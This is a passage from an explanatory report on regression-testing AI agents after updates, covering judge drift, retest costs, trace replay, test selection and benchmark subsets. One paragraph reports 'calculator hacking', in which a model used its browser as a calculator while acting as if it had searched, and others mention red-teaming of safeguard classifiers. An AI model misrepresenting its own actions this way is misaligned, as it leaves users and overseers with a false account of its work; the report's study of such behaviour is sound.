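| Nova Lite | +0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to 6.8) | Dropped, not shown to be better |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | Dropped, not shown to be better |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) | Dropped, worse |

Verint's written rule was to eliminate models with a measurable decrease in correctness, and only Nova Micro had one. The verdict for Nova Lite and Gemma should have been inconclusive. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that their small test sets may have led them to eliminate some models unnecessarily.

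Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest estimates, but it cost more and was missing from several of the regions Verint needed. Qwen3-32B was the cheapest finalist and was available in all of them. Qwen3-32B's gain on the internal questions may come partly from answering more often. It replied "I don't know" to 3% of them, compared with 12% for the old model. The judge is instructed to mark that reply as incorrect, although Verint prefers it to a confident wrong answer.

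Finally, Casey and colleagues tested five rewritten prompts on Nova 2 Lite, and none was clearly better than the old prompt on both the internal questions and HotpotQA. Amazon's automatic optimiser lowered correctness on HotpotQA by an estimated 3.3 points. Two prompts from MIPROv2 gained 8.0 and 6.6 points on the internal questions but showed no gain on HotpotQA, and they made the model decline to answer more often. Putting key instructions in capitals gave small gains on both sets that could be due to chance.

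### When the judge changes

A judge is a model with a prompt, so a developer may have to replace it too. Suppose the shop's agent stays at 90% accuracy, but a new judge accepts only 85% of correct answers instead of 90.5%. The judged score falls from 85.2% to about 80.3%, nearly the same as a real ten-point regression would produce under the old judge. Changing only the judge's prompt can have the same effect. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated an unannounced change of this kind by keeping the judge model and instructing it to choose the lower score whenever an answer was borderline between two.

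The simplest protection is to keep the judge's model and prompt fixed while comparing two versions of the product. If the judge has to change, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first running the new judge on a frozen set of answers from the same field. If the new judge can no longer separate good answers from bad ones, the developer shouldn't use it. If it ranks the answers differently, the old scores can't be converted, and the developer has to grade the old outputs again. A numerical adjustment is enough only if all the scores have shifted together. A newer judge may be stricter or more lenient, so the developer can't infer the adjustment from its release date.

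Even an unchanged judge adds some noise. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a judge that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), regrading the same recorded runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for two agents. Rerunning the agents gave similar values of 1.21 and 0.70 points. The shop can measure the judge's noise without rerunning its product by grading its saved traces several times. It can also use the traces to run a new judge on the old version's answers after the vendor has retired the old model.

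## What does a full retest cost, and how far can it be cut?

A developer can regrade saved traces cheaply, but a changed product has to produce new ones, and every run costs money. The bill for a retest is roughly

versions tested × scenarios × runs per scenario × cost per run + fixed labour

A scenario here is one test task. Fixed labour is work that doesn't grow with the number of runs, such as building a test copy of the payment system.

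Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, the source of one of the sample-size formulas above, gives an example with 50 scenarios, 100 runs of each and a cost of $5 to $15 per run. Testing one version takes 5,000 runs and costs $25,000 to $75,000 before labour. Running the baseline as many times doubles the cost to $50,000–$150,000, and the test still misses a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% more than a third of the time. Using the 217 runs per scenario for each version calculated earlier brings the total to 21,700 runs, at a cost of $108,500 to $325,500.

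These figures are the cost of a separate verdict on each of the 50 scenarios. A developer who knows the old pass rate and only wants to check whether the overall rate has fallen from 90% to 80% needs about 100 runs, or two per scenario, which cost $500 to $1,500. Most developers will probably want something in between, such as a verdict on each of a few groups of scenarios.

### What agent runs cost in practice

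Bhardwaj's own experiments were far cheaper than the illustration, at $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. The tasks were short. (Even three cents is hard to reconcile with the paper's average costs by model, which never exceed a third of a cent per run and would put the whole study at $25 or less.)

Most published costs for longer agent tasks lie between these extremes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collects costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what it cost in June 2026 to run three frontier models once through several benchmarks. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) gives costs for command-line tasks, and *PiSAs* (2026) gives costs for tests of whether agents that serve several users share information appropriately.

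| Type of task | Cost per run | 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks in Bhardwaj's experiments | $0.03 | $150 |
| Information sharing, by system design (*PiSAs*) | $0.08–0.41 | $420–2,030 |
| Airline customer service, median (Ndzomga) | $0.44 | $2,200 |
| Command-line tasks, medians of four agents (*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*) | $0.44–2.47 | $2,200–12,350 |
| Software repair, three frontier models (Shi and colleagues) | $1.43–1.87 | $7,150–9,350 |
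| Software repair, median (Ndzomga) | $3.26 | $16,300 |
| Bhardwaj's illustration | $5–15 | $25,000–75,000 |

The customer-service median of $0.44 per run is the closest match for the shop. At that rate, 100 runs of each of its 50 scenarios would cost $2,200, and testing both versions with 90% power would cost about $9,500. But costs vary widely with the model and harness, from one cent to $3.61 per customer-service task and from eight cents to $32 per software repair. Price per token is also a poor guide to cost per run. Among the four command-line agents, the one with the lowest cost per run used the model with the highest price per token. The shop should measure its own cost on a few runs of the new version, because the change itself may alter the cost. For example, one release of Qwen Code used 52% more tokens than the release before it.

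Repeated runs soon become the main expense. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, with one run per task for each combination of agent and benchmark. Running each task eight times would cost about $320,000.

### Costs beyond the model

The shop can't let an untested agent use its real payment system, so it needs a *tool environment*, a test copy of its systems with invented orders that is reset to the same state before each run. For a shop, the cost of this is mostly labour and doesn't rise with the number of runs. In research benchmarks, hardware can cost as much as running the model. On MLE-Bench, where agents train machine-learning models for 75 competitions, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts one pass at about $5,500, including $2,700 for graphics processors.

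A simulator can replace part of a full retest. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes one for customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer and also answers the agent's tool calls, so testers don't have to build a database. The shop would save labour but pay for extra model calls, and would still have to test the refund tool separately.

Grading can cost more than the run. On PaperBench, where agents try to replicate research papers, one agent's attempt cost about $400 per paper. A small judge model graded it for $66, while a stronger one would have cost about $830. Human grading is slower. If the shop needs 200 human-graded answers from each of the two versions to calibrate its judge, and each answer takes three minutes, grading takes 20 hours of work. It takes 60 if three people grade every answer together, as Verint's graders did.

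Expert red-teaming can cost more than everything else in a retest. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the last of Anthropic's classifier systems described above. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time alone would cost about $174,000, more than twice the top of Bhardwaj's range for one version. A 74-hour exercise like the one Trajectory Labs carried out would cost $7,400 at the same rate.

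The cost of delay is harder to estimate. If each run takes two minutes, 5,000 runs take a week one after another but less than two hours with 100 running at once. Human work doesn't speed up in the same way, and bug bounties can take months. Until the retest is finished, customers keep using the old version, with any fault the update was meant to fix, and a vendor's retirement date may be getting closer.

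### Shorter runs

Some methods save money within each run by ending it early. Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers on past runs by other agents, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. Both score the trace after every step, and the run ends when either score is high enough. On a software-repair benchmark, this ended 35% of runs early and saved 26% of all steps, and 95% of the predictions were correct. Measured pass rates changed by 1.1 points on average.

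In a regression test, this method can miss errors that occur after the run is stopped. In one example, the agent makes the right fix at step 23 of 45, and an observer who knew the solution could stop there. But the most common regression in Toloka's tests was an extra action, often after the correct one. A classifier that stopped the run at the correct refund would record a pass and miss the second refund. An average shift of a point or two also uses up much of a three-point non-inferiority margin.

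Limiting how much computing each run may use also saves money, but the shop should test with the same limits as its live product. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising such limits changes both the measured capability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve.

### AgentAssay's savings

AgentAssay combines several methods to reduce the number of runs. Bhardwaj tested them, adding one at a time, on agents for e-commerce, customer support and code generation, using four models.

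| Method | Runs per check | Cost per check | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| + comparison of trace features | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| + adaptive number of runs | 20.3 | $0.058 | 86% |
| + analysis of old traces | 0 | $0 | 94% |

The savings hardly differed by type of task. The sequential test saved 77.7% on e-commerce, 77.5% on customer support and 78.2% on code generation, and the full system saved 100% on all three.

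This consistency arose because every run passed, and a sequential test with no failures always stops at the same point, here after 22 runs. With an agent that sometimes fails, the saving would be closer to half.

The 0% power has the same explanation. The pass rate had not declined, so tests of it correctly found no decline. Bhardwaj defines "power" as how often a method detected a change in behaviour, and leaves experiments with deliberately introduced regressions for a later version of the paper. The checks were also not independent, because they must have reused runs. The 250 checks with a fixed number of runs would have needed 25,000 separate runs, over three times as many as the whole study.

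**Trace features.** AgentAssay reduces each trace to 14 numbers, which describe things like the mix of tools, the number of steps, the length of the output, errors and cost. It then compares the two versions with Hotelling's T² test, which extends the ordinary t-test to several measurements at once. With *n* runs of each version, the statistic is

T² = (*n*/2) × **d**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**d**

where **d** lists the differences between the two versions' averages and **S** records how the measurements vary, separately and together, from run to run. A difference counts for more if that measurement is normally steady.

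These numbers can change without a decline in quality. If the new version checks each order twice and writes shorter replies, the test may raise an alarm even though every refund is correct. If it refunds $48 instead of $38, with the same tool calls and a reply of the same length, the 14 numbers don't change and the test misses the error. A feature alarm is a reason to read some traces, but weak grounds for blocking a release.

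AgentAssay runs the product about ten times, measures how much the trace features vary, and uses that to set the total number of runs. Bhardwaj recommends 15 to 25 runs for a steady agent. In the experiment, adjusting the number of runs this way changed almost nothing. The method is also designed to detect shifts in the trace features, so it can miss an agent that follows the same steps every time but gets one refund in five wrong. With 20 runs and a known baseline, the shop would detect a fall in correct refunds from 90% to 80% only about 37% of the time.

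The 100% saving comes from analysing runs the developer already has. With these old traces, the shop could check whether last month's agent ever refunded an order twice, or find that its tests never use three of its ten tools. But old traces can't show what a new model would do, because the new model didn't produce them. Bhardwaj also lists regression detection as a test that needs new runs of the new version, so the developer can reuse only the baseline's traces.

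In the paper's worked example, running 50 customer-support scenarios 100 times each, at $0.15 per run, costs $750. AgentAssay's methods cut this to $11.10, partly by using only old traces for 35 of the scenarios, so the new version is never tested on them. Each of the other 15 gets 18 runs, 14 on a cheaper stand-in model and only four on the model customers will get. The chance of seeing at least one failure in four runs is 34% at a 90% pass rate and 59% at 80%, so four runs provide very little evidence about any one scenario. The example also starts the sequential test from earlier results. This keeps the error rates under control only if the pass rate has barely changed, which is what the test is supposed to check.

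Two of the savings are real. If the shop has a long record of the old version, it needs about 100 new runs per scenario to look for a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, rather than 434 runs across both versions. A sequential test reduces this to about 54 runs on average. At $0.44 per run, the cost per scenario falls from $191 to an average of $24. For the comparison to be valid, the old record must have used the same tasks, tool environment and grader.

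### Replaying a recorded failure

Recorded runs are more useful when the developer can rerun part of them. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, present a tool that turns a recorded failure into a regression test. One of their six examples is an agent that confuses an order number with an amount of money. In the shop, this would mean refunding $4,471 for order 4471. Suppose the shop responds by adding a cap to the refund tool. Chronicle would test the cap as follows:

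1. Developers mark the *boundaries* in the agent's code, which are the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or decides where to go next.
2. During a live run, Chronicle saves the input and output each time the agent crosses a boundary, along with details such as the model version. It numbers the crossings of each boundary, so the first and second model calls have separate records.
3. After the failure, the developer chooses which crossings to run afresh. Here the first model call comes from the record, including its request for $4,471. The refund tool runs afresh with the new cap, in a test environment, and so does the final model call.
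4. Chronicle gives the first crossing of a recorded boundary the first saved output, the second crossing the second output, and so on. If the new code crosses that boundary more or fewer times than the old code did, the replay stops with an error.
5. A short check then confirms that the tool refused the refund.

Chawla and Koul call this *cut-point replay*. In *full replay*, every crossing comes from the record, so the test makes no model calls but checks only the code between the boundaries. A full replay would return the old $4,471 refund whether or not the tool had a cap.

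The count in the fourth step can miss a change in the order of calls. Suppose the old code looked up order 4471 and then order 4472, and the new code looks up 4472 first. There are still two lookups, so Chronicle raises no error, but each order gets the other's details. Chawla and Koul propose checking the order of calls, but the version they tested did not include this check. Chronicle also can't control a source of variation that nobody marked, such as a clock or a database that a tool reads without recording it.

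On all six recorded failures, cut-point replay failed the faulty code and passed both the repaired code and a harmless rewording. Replaying every boundary from the record failed every version, including the repaired code. In one of these failures, a trade, the agent read a request for about $1,000 of shares as a request for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, such as changing a number or reversing a comparison. Cut-point replay caught 51 of them, and full replay caught none. Of the 141 that cut-point replay missed, 110 did not change the recorded request, and 31 changed details, like a status label, that the test was designed to ignore. None of the missed alterations let the recorded unsafe action through.

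The main weakness is that each recording tests a single input. If someone accidentally raised the shop's cap from $100 to $1,000, the test would still pass, because the recorded input of $4,471 is above both. The shop would need further tests just below and just above $100. The evidence is also limited to six agents of three steps each, with simulated models. The same people wrote the failures, the repairs and the checks. The evidence shows that the mechanism works, but not how often it would catch faults in a real product.

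### Where a recording stops being valid

A recorded output remains valid as long as nothing that produced it has changed. The table applies this rule to each component.

| Changed component | Is replay valid? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Invalid for whole runs, partly valid for single responses | The new model may act differently at any step, and the record has no results for actions the old model never took |
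| Prompt or tool description | Partly valid | The model reads the new text, so it must answer afresh. Recorded tool results fit only while it makes the same calls |
| Tool code | Valid up to the tool's result | The recorded requests are real inputs. If the result changes, later model calls must run afresh |
| Harness code that handles model output | Valid until its result differs | The recorded output does not depend on this code, which can therefore run on it |
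| Harness code that builds model input | Partly valid | Replay shows what the model would receive, but not how it would respond |
| Retrieval index | Partly valid | Old queries can test the new search results, but the model must answer afresh from them |
| Safeguard classifier | Partly valid | It can judge recorded messages again, but real attackers would adapt to its decisions |

When a developer edits the code that converts an amount into a number, replaying thousands of recorded refund requests can test the edit for almost nothing. Replay would have caught the shop's first fault if the fault had been in the harness, but it came with a new model, and no old trace contained `$38.00`. When a classifier changes, the traces may also lack answers to requests that the old version blocked. A probe needs the model's internal activations, which an ordinary trace doesn't contain.

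Changed prompts are an intermediate case. *PRISM* (2026) tests a new prompt by sending the model a script of customer messages one at a time and answering its tool calls with prepared results. This works as long as the conversation stays close to the script. If the shop's new prompt makes the agent ask for a photo of the kettle, the next scripted message may instead give a card number.

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose a similar method for testing new models. The new model does its own reasoning but receives the tool results the old model got, and the developer compares the two models' conclusions. They had not yet evaluated the method. It is weak when the new model sends a tool a different query, because the recorded result answers the old model's query.

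A simulator can at least detect when a call doesn't match its recordings. The one in *Firefly* (2026) searches its records for similar calls, uses a language model to adapt the old result if the difference is minor, and returns an error if nothing fits. In successful runs, 75.8% of the agent's calls exactly matched those of the reference solution. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls had major differences from the recorded ones. Recordings therefore seem least useful in failed runs, although the simulator's errors may have caused some of those failures.

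*The Replay Gap* (2026) tested whether old logs can predict the effect of changing the model. The experiment copied agents' runs partway through, continued them with a different model, and compared the results with a prediction pieced together from logs. The prediction was wrong on every outcome related to success. Even continuing with the same model at temperature zero did not always reproduce the original run. With one small model, 90% to 96% of the continuations diverged from the original, and with another, half did.

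For a new model, it works better to keep the old conversation and generate only the next response. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with real ChatGPT conversations from before each release, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the new model answer that message, and used a grader model to estimate how often it would misbehave. After release, they measured the same behaviour in real use, covering about 1.3 million conversations in four deployments.

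When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones, which is accurate enough to warn of a large rise but too rough to detect a small regression. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, though they were better for most behaviours that changed substantially.

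The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and live environments. If the two had matched, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

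Simulated sessions are harder to match to real ones when tools are involved, because a real coding session may include hundreds of calls that read or change files. In a separate test on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, a language model made up the tool results. Another model, shown a real session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The shop could similarly give a simulator its old orders and payment records.

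Replaying ordinary traffic can miss rare harms. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million simulated ones, so developers still have to test deliberately harmful requests.

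## Which tests can be skipped after a given change?

Replay makes some tests cheaper to run. A developer can save more by leaving out tests that a change can't affect, and for ordinary code there is a proven way to find them. Rothermel and Harrold (1997), in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, describe it as follows:

1. Draw a map of the old program in which each statement is a point and each arrow leads to a statement that can run next.
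2. Run every test on the old version and record which arrows it follows.
3. After the change, draw the same map for the new version and trace both maps together from the start.
4. Wherever the next statement differs between the two maps, select every test that followed the arrow to that point in the old version.

One example is a small program that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1, which should produce an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. An edit adds a statement to the branch that handles errors and deletes one from the loop that processes the numbers. The method selects the second and third tests and skips the first, which doesn't run either changed part of the code. If the edit instead adds a check at the start of the program, the method selects all three.

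Rothermel and Harrold proved that the method is *safe*, meaning that it selects every test in the existing suite that can expose a fault in the new version. The proof requires three conditions:

- The suite contains no obsolete tests.
- The old version finished every test and gave the correct output.
- Everything except the code stays the same between the old run and the new one.

Under these conditions, a test that runs the same statements in the same order must give the same result as before, and that result was correct. The guarantee covers only the existing tests, so safe test selection won't find a fault that none of them exercises.

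An AI product breaks the third condition. Resetting the test orders before each run doesn't remove the model's randomness, and Chawla and Koul point out that retries change how often a step runs. The second condition also weakens, because an agent may pass a test nine times in ten. If a change can't reach a test, the only guarantee is that the test's pass rate stays the same, and its next result may still differ.

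### Sixty tests out of 400

Suppose the shop has 400 end-to-end tests, and saved traces show that 60 of them call the refund tool. A developer fixes a rounding error in the tool's code without changing the tool's description, parameters or result format. The other 340 tests never run the new code, and they give the model the same input as before, so the developer can skip them.

The list of 60 may be incomplete because the agent doesn't always take the same steps. If it offers a refund in one out of ten runs of a test, there is a 90% chance that a single trace won't include the offer, and a 35% chance that none of ten traces will. The shop should therefore build the list from all its saved traces of the current version.

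Leung and White, whose scheme for sorting tests came up earlier, also worked out that selecting tests saves money only if choosing them costs less than running the ones left out. At $0.44 per run, the median for the airline customer-service tests above, running the 340 tests once costs about $150. Paying an engineer to spend an afternoon choosing tests by hand would probably cost more. Looking up tool calls in the traces automatically costs almost nothing, and if each test needs 100 runs, skipping the 340 tests saves about $15,000.

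Now suppose the developer rewords the refund tool's description. The harness includes the description in the model's input in every conversation, so all 400 tests depend on it. The new wording might lead the agent to offer a refund to a customer who only asked where a parcel was. The tests that would reveal this are among the 340 that never called the tool. An edited description can even cause an agent to call a different tool, as in the train-search example.

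A new system prompt or model also affects all 400 tests, so a safe method selects the whole suite, as with the check at the start of the averaging program. If a product handles refunds and deliveries with separate agents, each with its own prompt, testers can still skip the delivery tests when only the refund prompt changes.

After a change to the retrieval index, the safeguard classifier or the code that builds the model's input, the developer can use the partial replays described earlier to narrow down which tests to rerun. The replays identify tests where the search results, the classifier's decisions or the rebuilt input differ from the saved ones, without calling the main model. These checks are not strictly safe, because a fresh run may produce a search or a message that no saved trace contains.

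After a change to the prompt or the model, the developer can't be certain which tests are safe to skip. They have to estimate which test results are most likely to get worse, and some estimates will be wrong.

### CASPER: ranking slices by likely decline

CASPER, by Muse and colleagues, makes this estimate for slices rather than single tests. They built it for agents that repair software and tested it on mini-swe-agent, a simple open-source agent, with the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. It works as follows:

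1. **Describe each old run.** The old version attempts every issue once. CASPER reduces each trace to ten *behavioural signals*, such as the share of steps spent on testing, how often the agent returns to the same file, and whether it edits the files that the reference solution edits.
2. **Search for slices.** A genetic algorithm starts with random ways of dividing the 500 issues into slices, then repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. A good division puts issues with the same outcome and similar signals together, and keeps different slices far apart. Each slice holds between five and 19 issues.
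3. **Run a sample.** The new version attempts one to four issues from each slice.
4. **Classify the slices.** A classifier labels each slice as regressed, improved or unchanged. It uses the change in the sample's failure rate and the fraction of the slice that the sample covers. Muse and colleagues trained it on other changes for which they had full results.
5. **Rank the slices.** A second model, trained on the old runs, predicts success from the signals. CASPER measures how much this prediction shifts between the old and new runs. It lists regressed slices first, then improved ones, then unchanged ones, with the largest shifts first within each group.

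The developer then tests or inspects the slices from the top of the list until the budget runs out.

Muse and colleagues tried this on two model changes and two prompt changes from the agent's development history. In the first prompt change, the developers rewrote the instructions for submitting a solution, and in the second, they replaced text commands with formal tool calls. The baseline for the ranking was a random order. The score in the table is the share of regressed slices found, averaged over different budgets.

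| Change | Issues solved | Regressed slices | Random order | CASPER, 1 issue per slice | CASPER, 4 issues per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 → Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% → 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet → Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% → 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Submission instructions | 56.4% → 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Tool calls instead of text | 37.8% → 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

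CASPER beat the random order every time, by 8% to 34% with one issue sampled per slice and by 37% to 46% with four. Sampling four issues from each of the 52 slices takes 208 runs, or 42% of the suite, before the developer has tested any slice in full. Sampling one per slice takes only about a tenth of the suite but gives a much weaker ranking.

The gains may also be smaller than reported. A random order should score about 0.5 if the budgets range from nothing to the whole suite, but the reported baselines score between 0.40 and 0.45. The comparison is still fair if the curves stop before the whole suite. Otherwise, CASPER with one issue per slice did no better than chance on either model change. The figures for each change also come from the best of 12 variants of the method, chosen after the results were known. On the Claude update, the variants with four issues per slice scored from 0.45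 to 0.60.

Two features of the test set-up matter to anyone using the method. First, Muse and colleagues discarded slices at random until half of the remaining ones had regressed, whereas in the Claude update only seven of 52 actually had. Second, they counted a slice as regressed if its failure rate rose at all, based on one set of results per version. This creates some false regressions, because the search groups issues that passed, including borderline ones that passed by luck, and some of those will fail next time even if nothing has changed.

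On average, 97% to 98% of the issues in a CASPER slice had the same outcome, compared with 74% to 84% in clusters from two standard methods, Gaussian mixture models and HDBSCAN. This is largely because CASPER used the outcomes in its search, while the clustering methods grouped issues by their signals alone.

All the evidence comes from software repair. To use CASPER, the shop would need its own signals, perhaps the number of lookups before a refund or the number of repeated calls. It would then have to retune the search and collect full results from several past updates to train the classifier.

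### Predicting single flips

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which individual items would become negative flips. They studied six updates of open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3, Gemma 1.1 to 2, and Llama 2 to 3. They treated the Llama 2 to 3 update separately because Llama 3 was so much stronger. The six benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and GPQA (multiple choice), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programs). Each model answered every item once at temperature zero.

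| Signal | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Probability the model assigns to its own answer |
| Logit margin | Gap between the scores of the two leading options |
| Attention entropy | How widely the model's attention spreads over the input |
| Output divergence | Difference between the versions' probabilities for the answer options |
| Likelihood drift | Difference between the probabilities the versions assign to the same answer text |
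| Token-level divergence | Difference between the versions' probabilities for each next token |
| Representation drift | Difference between the versions' internal activations on the same text |

Sheng and Lu tested whether adding another signal to the new model's confidence improved predictions of flips. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen item that stayed correct. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

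On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85 across the five main updates. Output divergence scored higher, but trivially, because any change to a correct answer makes it wrong. On GSM8K, confidence scored 0.62 to 0.78, and no other signal helped consistently. On the harder MATH problems, the confidence score fell to between 0.57 and 0.68. Adding likelihood drift raised it by 0.055 to 0.079 for three updates and made almost no difference for the other two.

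Code gave the least stable results. On HumanEval, adding likelihood drift changed the AUROC by between −0.11 and +0.22, depending on the update. That benchmark had only 10 to 17 flips per update, so much of the spread could be chance. Sheng and Lu suggest, but haven't tested, that confidence works on multiple choice because the answer is a single decision, whereas one wrong line can break a program even if every line looks likely. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one, and nobody knows in advance which signal will be best.

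These signals are hard to use for test selection for two practical reasons. First, they require the model's output scores, attention weights or internal activations, which vendors of closed models don't expose, so developers who use those models can't compute the signals. Second, most of the signals require the new model's answer, and a developer who has that answer can simply grade it if the test has an automatic grader. The signals could still help to decide which answers a person should check.

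The old model's confidence is available before the new model runs, but outside multiple choice it is a poor predictor of which items the new model will newly get wrong. Its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.84 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro but 0.44 to 0.64 on the coding benchmark HumanEval, where it did worse than chance for two updates.

Sheng and Lu also tried the signals as a safeguard in live use, by sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Because nobody knows in that setting which questions the old model would get right, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. Only one of the three cases they examined showed a clear net gain in accuracy, of 1.8 points on HumanEval, or about three problems.

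### Small representative subsets

Another approach is to choose a small subset of tests once and run it after every change. Researchers have mostly studied this for public benchmarks, where it works well for ranking many models with fewer runs. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) offers a 40-task subset that takes 17% of the runs and ranks 24 tested configurations in almost the same order as the full set.

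The scores are less accurate than the ranking. They differed from the full scores by 2.3 points on average and by up to 9.8. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, reports a similar error of 2.16 points for 50 chosen tasks, compared with 4.02 for a random sample balanced by difficulty. A two-point error is harmless when ranking agents ten points apart, but it matters if the shop is looking for a three-point decline. Running the old and new versions on the same subset cancels part of the error if the update affects the chosen and omitted tasks alike.

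A subset of tests may not predict the full score after the model changes, because the new model often differs from those used to choose the subset. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. All of them relied on new models resembling the old ones. For models stronger than those used to build the subset, few methods beat the average score on a random sample. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction fails "just when it is most needed", when a developer is evaluating a new model whose abilities are unknown.

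*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) built subsets from weaker models, tested them on the strongest 30%, and also found that most of the elaborate methods did worse than a random sample. The exception, similar to a method that Zhang and colleagues had proposed, corrects its predictions using its errors on the sampled questions. It held up on stronger models but did worse than the other methods on models similar to those used to build the subsets.

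Benchmark subsets are more reliable with new questions than with new models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that subsets chosen from a whole benchmark compared models almost as well on new questions from that benchmark as on the original ones, with a slight loss when the subset came from a single subject.

A new harness can also make predictions of agents' scores less accurate. Ndzomga tested subsets on eight agent benchmarks. The best methods explained 90% of the variation in scores when predicting the score of one unseen agent, but only 65% when predicting scores for agents in an unseen harness. The predicted scores still put about 90% of agent pairs in the right order.

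Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. A task that half of the agents pass is the most useful for telling which agent is better, while one that they all pass doesn't help. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. On the airline customer-service benchmark, it cut 50 tasks to 28 and saved about $10 per pass through the benchmark.

This rule keeps the wrong tasks for regression testing. The agent passes most of the tasks that belong in a regression suite nearly every time, so they would fall outside the 30% to 70% band. For example, if every earlier version blocked the same crude fraud attempt, the shop can't use that test to rank the versions, but still needs it to detect an update that breaks the defence. The rule also needs results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark, which a shop with one agent may not have.

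Predicting one benchmark from others is even less precise. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted 35 of 49 benchmarks from a model's other scores with a median error below 15%, where 15% of a score of 80 is 12 points.

*GRASP* (2026) has a sampling rule better suited to regressions. It describes a system that writes new skills for an agent and tests each one before adding it. The system tests each skill on a sample spread across task types, with up to half drawn from tasks the agent previously passed and up to half from tasks it failed. It accepts a skill only if the skill fixes more tasks than it breaks and breaks no more than a fixed number. The shop could use the same rule for a small prompt edit, but with a larger share of previously passed tasks, since only those can regress.

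Even a well-designed sample will miss narrow failures. Suppose an update breaks eight of the shop's 400 tests completely. A random sample of 80 tests has an 84% chance of including at least one of the eight. If the update breaks only one test, the chance is 20%. Sampling 80 tests per update without repeats would at least run every test once over five updates.

### What to run after each change

Some tests are too important to leave to a sample. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* proposes a frozen set of high-value cases, drawn from core workflows and earlier failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, a prompt template or the retrieval ranking changes, and after major document updates. For the shop, this set might include every fraud-attempt case, refunds just above and below the limit, and a case for each fault that has reached a customer.

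The following table combines the core set with the dependency checks and sampling described above.

| Change | Run | Sample | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool code, with the same description and result format | The tool's own tests and the 60 tests that call it | None | The other 340 |
| Tool description, or an added tool | Core set, the 60 tests, and tests where the agent should use a similar tool or none | The rest, from every slice | None |
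| System prompt | Core set and tests of the edited rule | The rest, from every slice | None |
| Model | All 400 tests at least once | Extra repeats, mainly for slices that look worse | None |
| Harness code that handles model output | Replay of all saved outputs, then tests whose result differs | A few complete runs | Tests with the same replayed result |
| Harness code that builds model input | Tests whose rebuilt input differs | A few complete runs | Tests with the same rebuilt input |
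| Retrieval index | Core set and tests whose saved searches return different passages | Other tests that search | Tests that never search |
| Safeguard classifier | All harmful requests, some fresh attacks, and tests with changed decisions | Harmless traffic, to count false blocks | Harmless tests with unchanged decisions |

The row for a new model is the strictest because dependency tracing can't rule out any tests and the methods for predicting which results will flip are unreliable. If the shop repeats a slice because it scored badly in the first run, it should judge the slice on the new runs alone, since part of the low score may have been bad luck.

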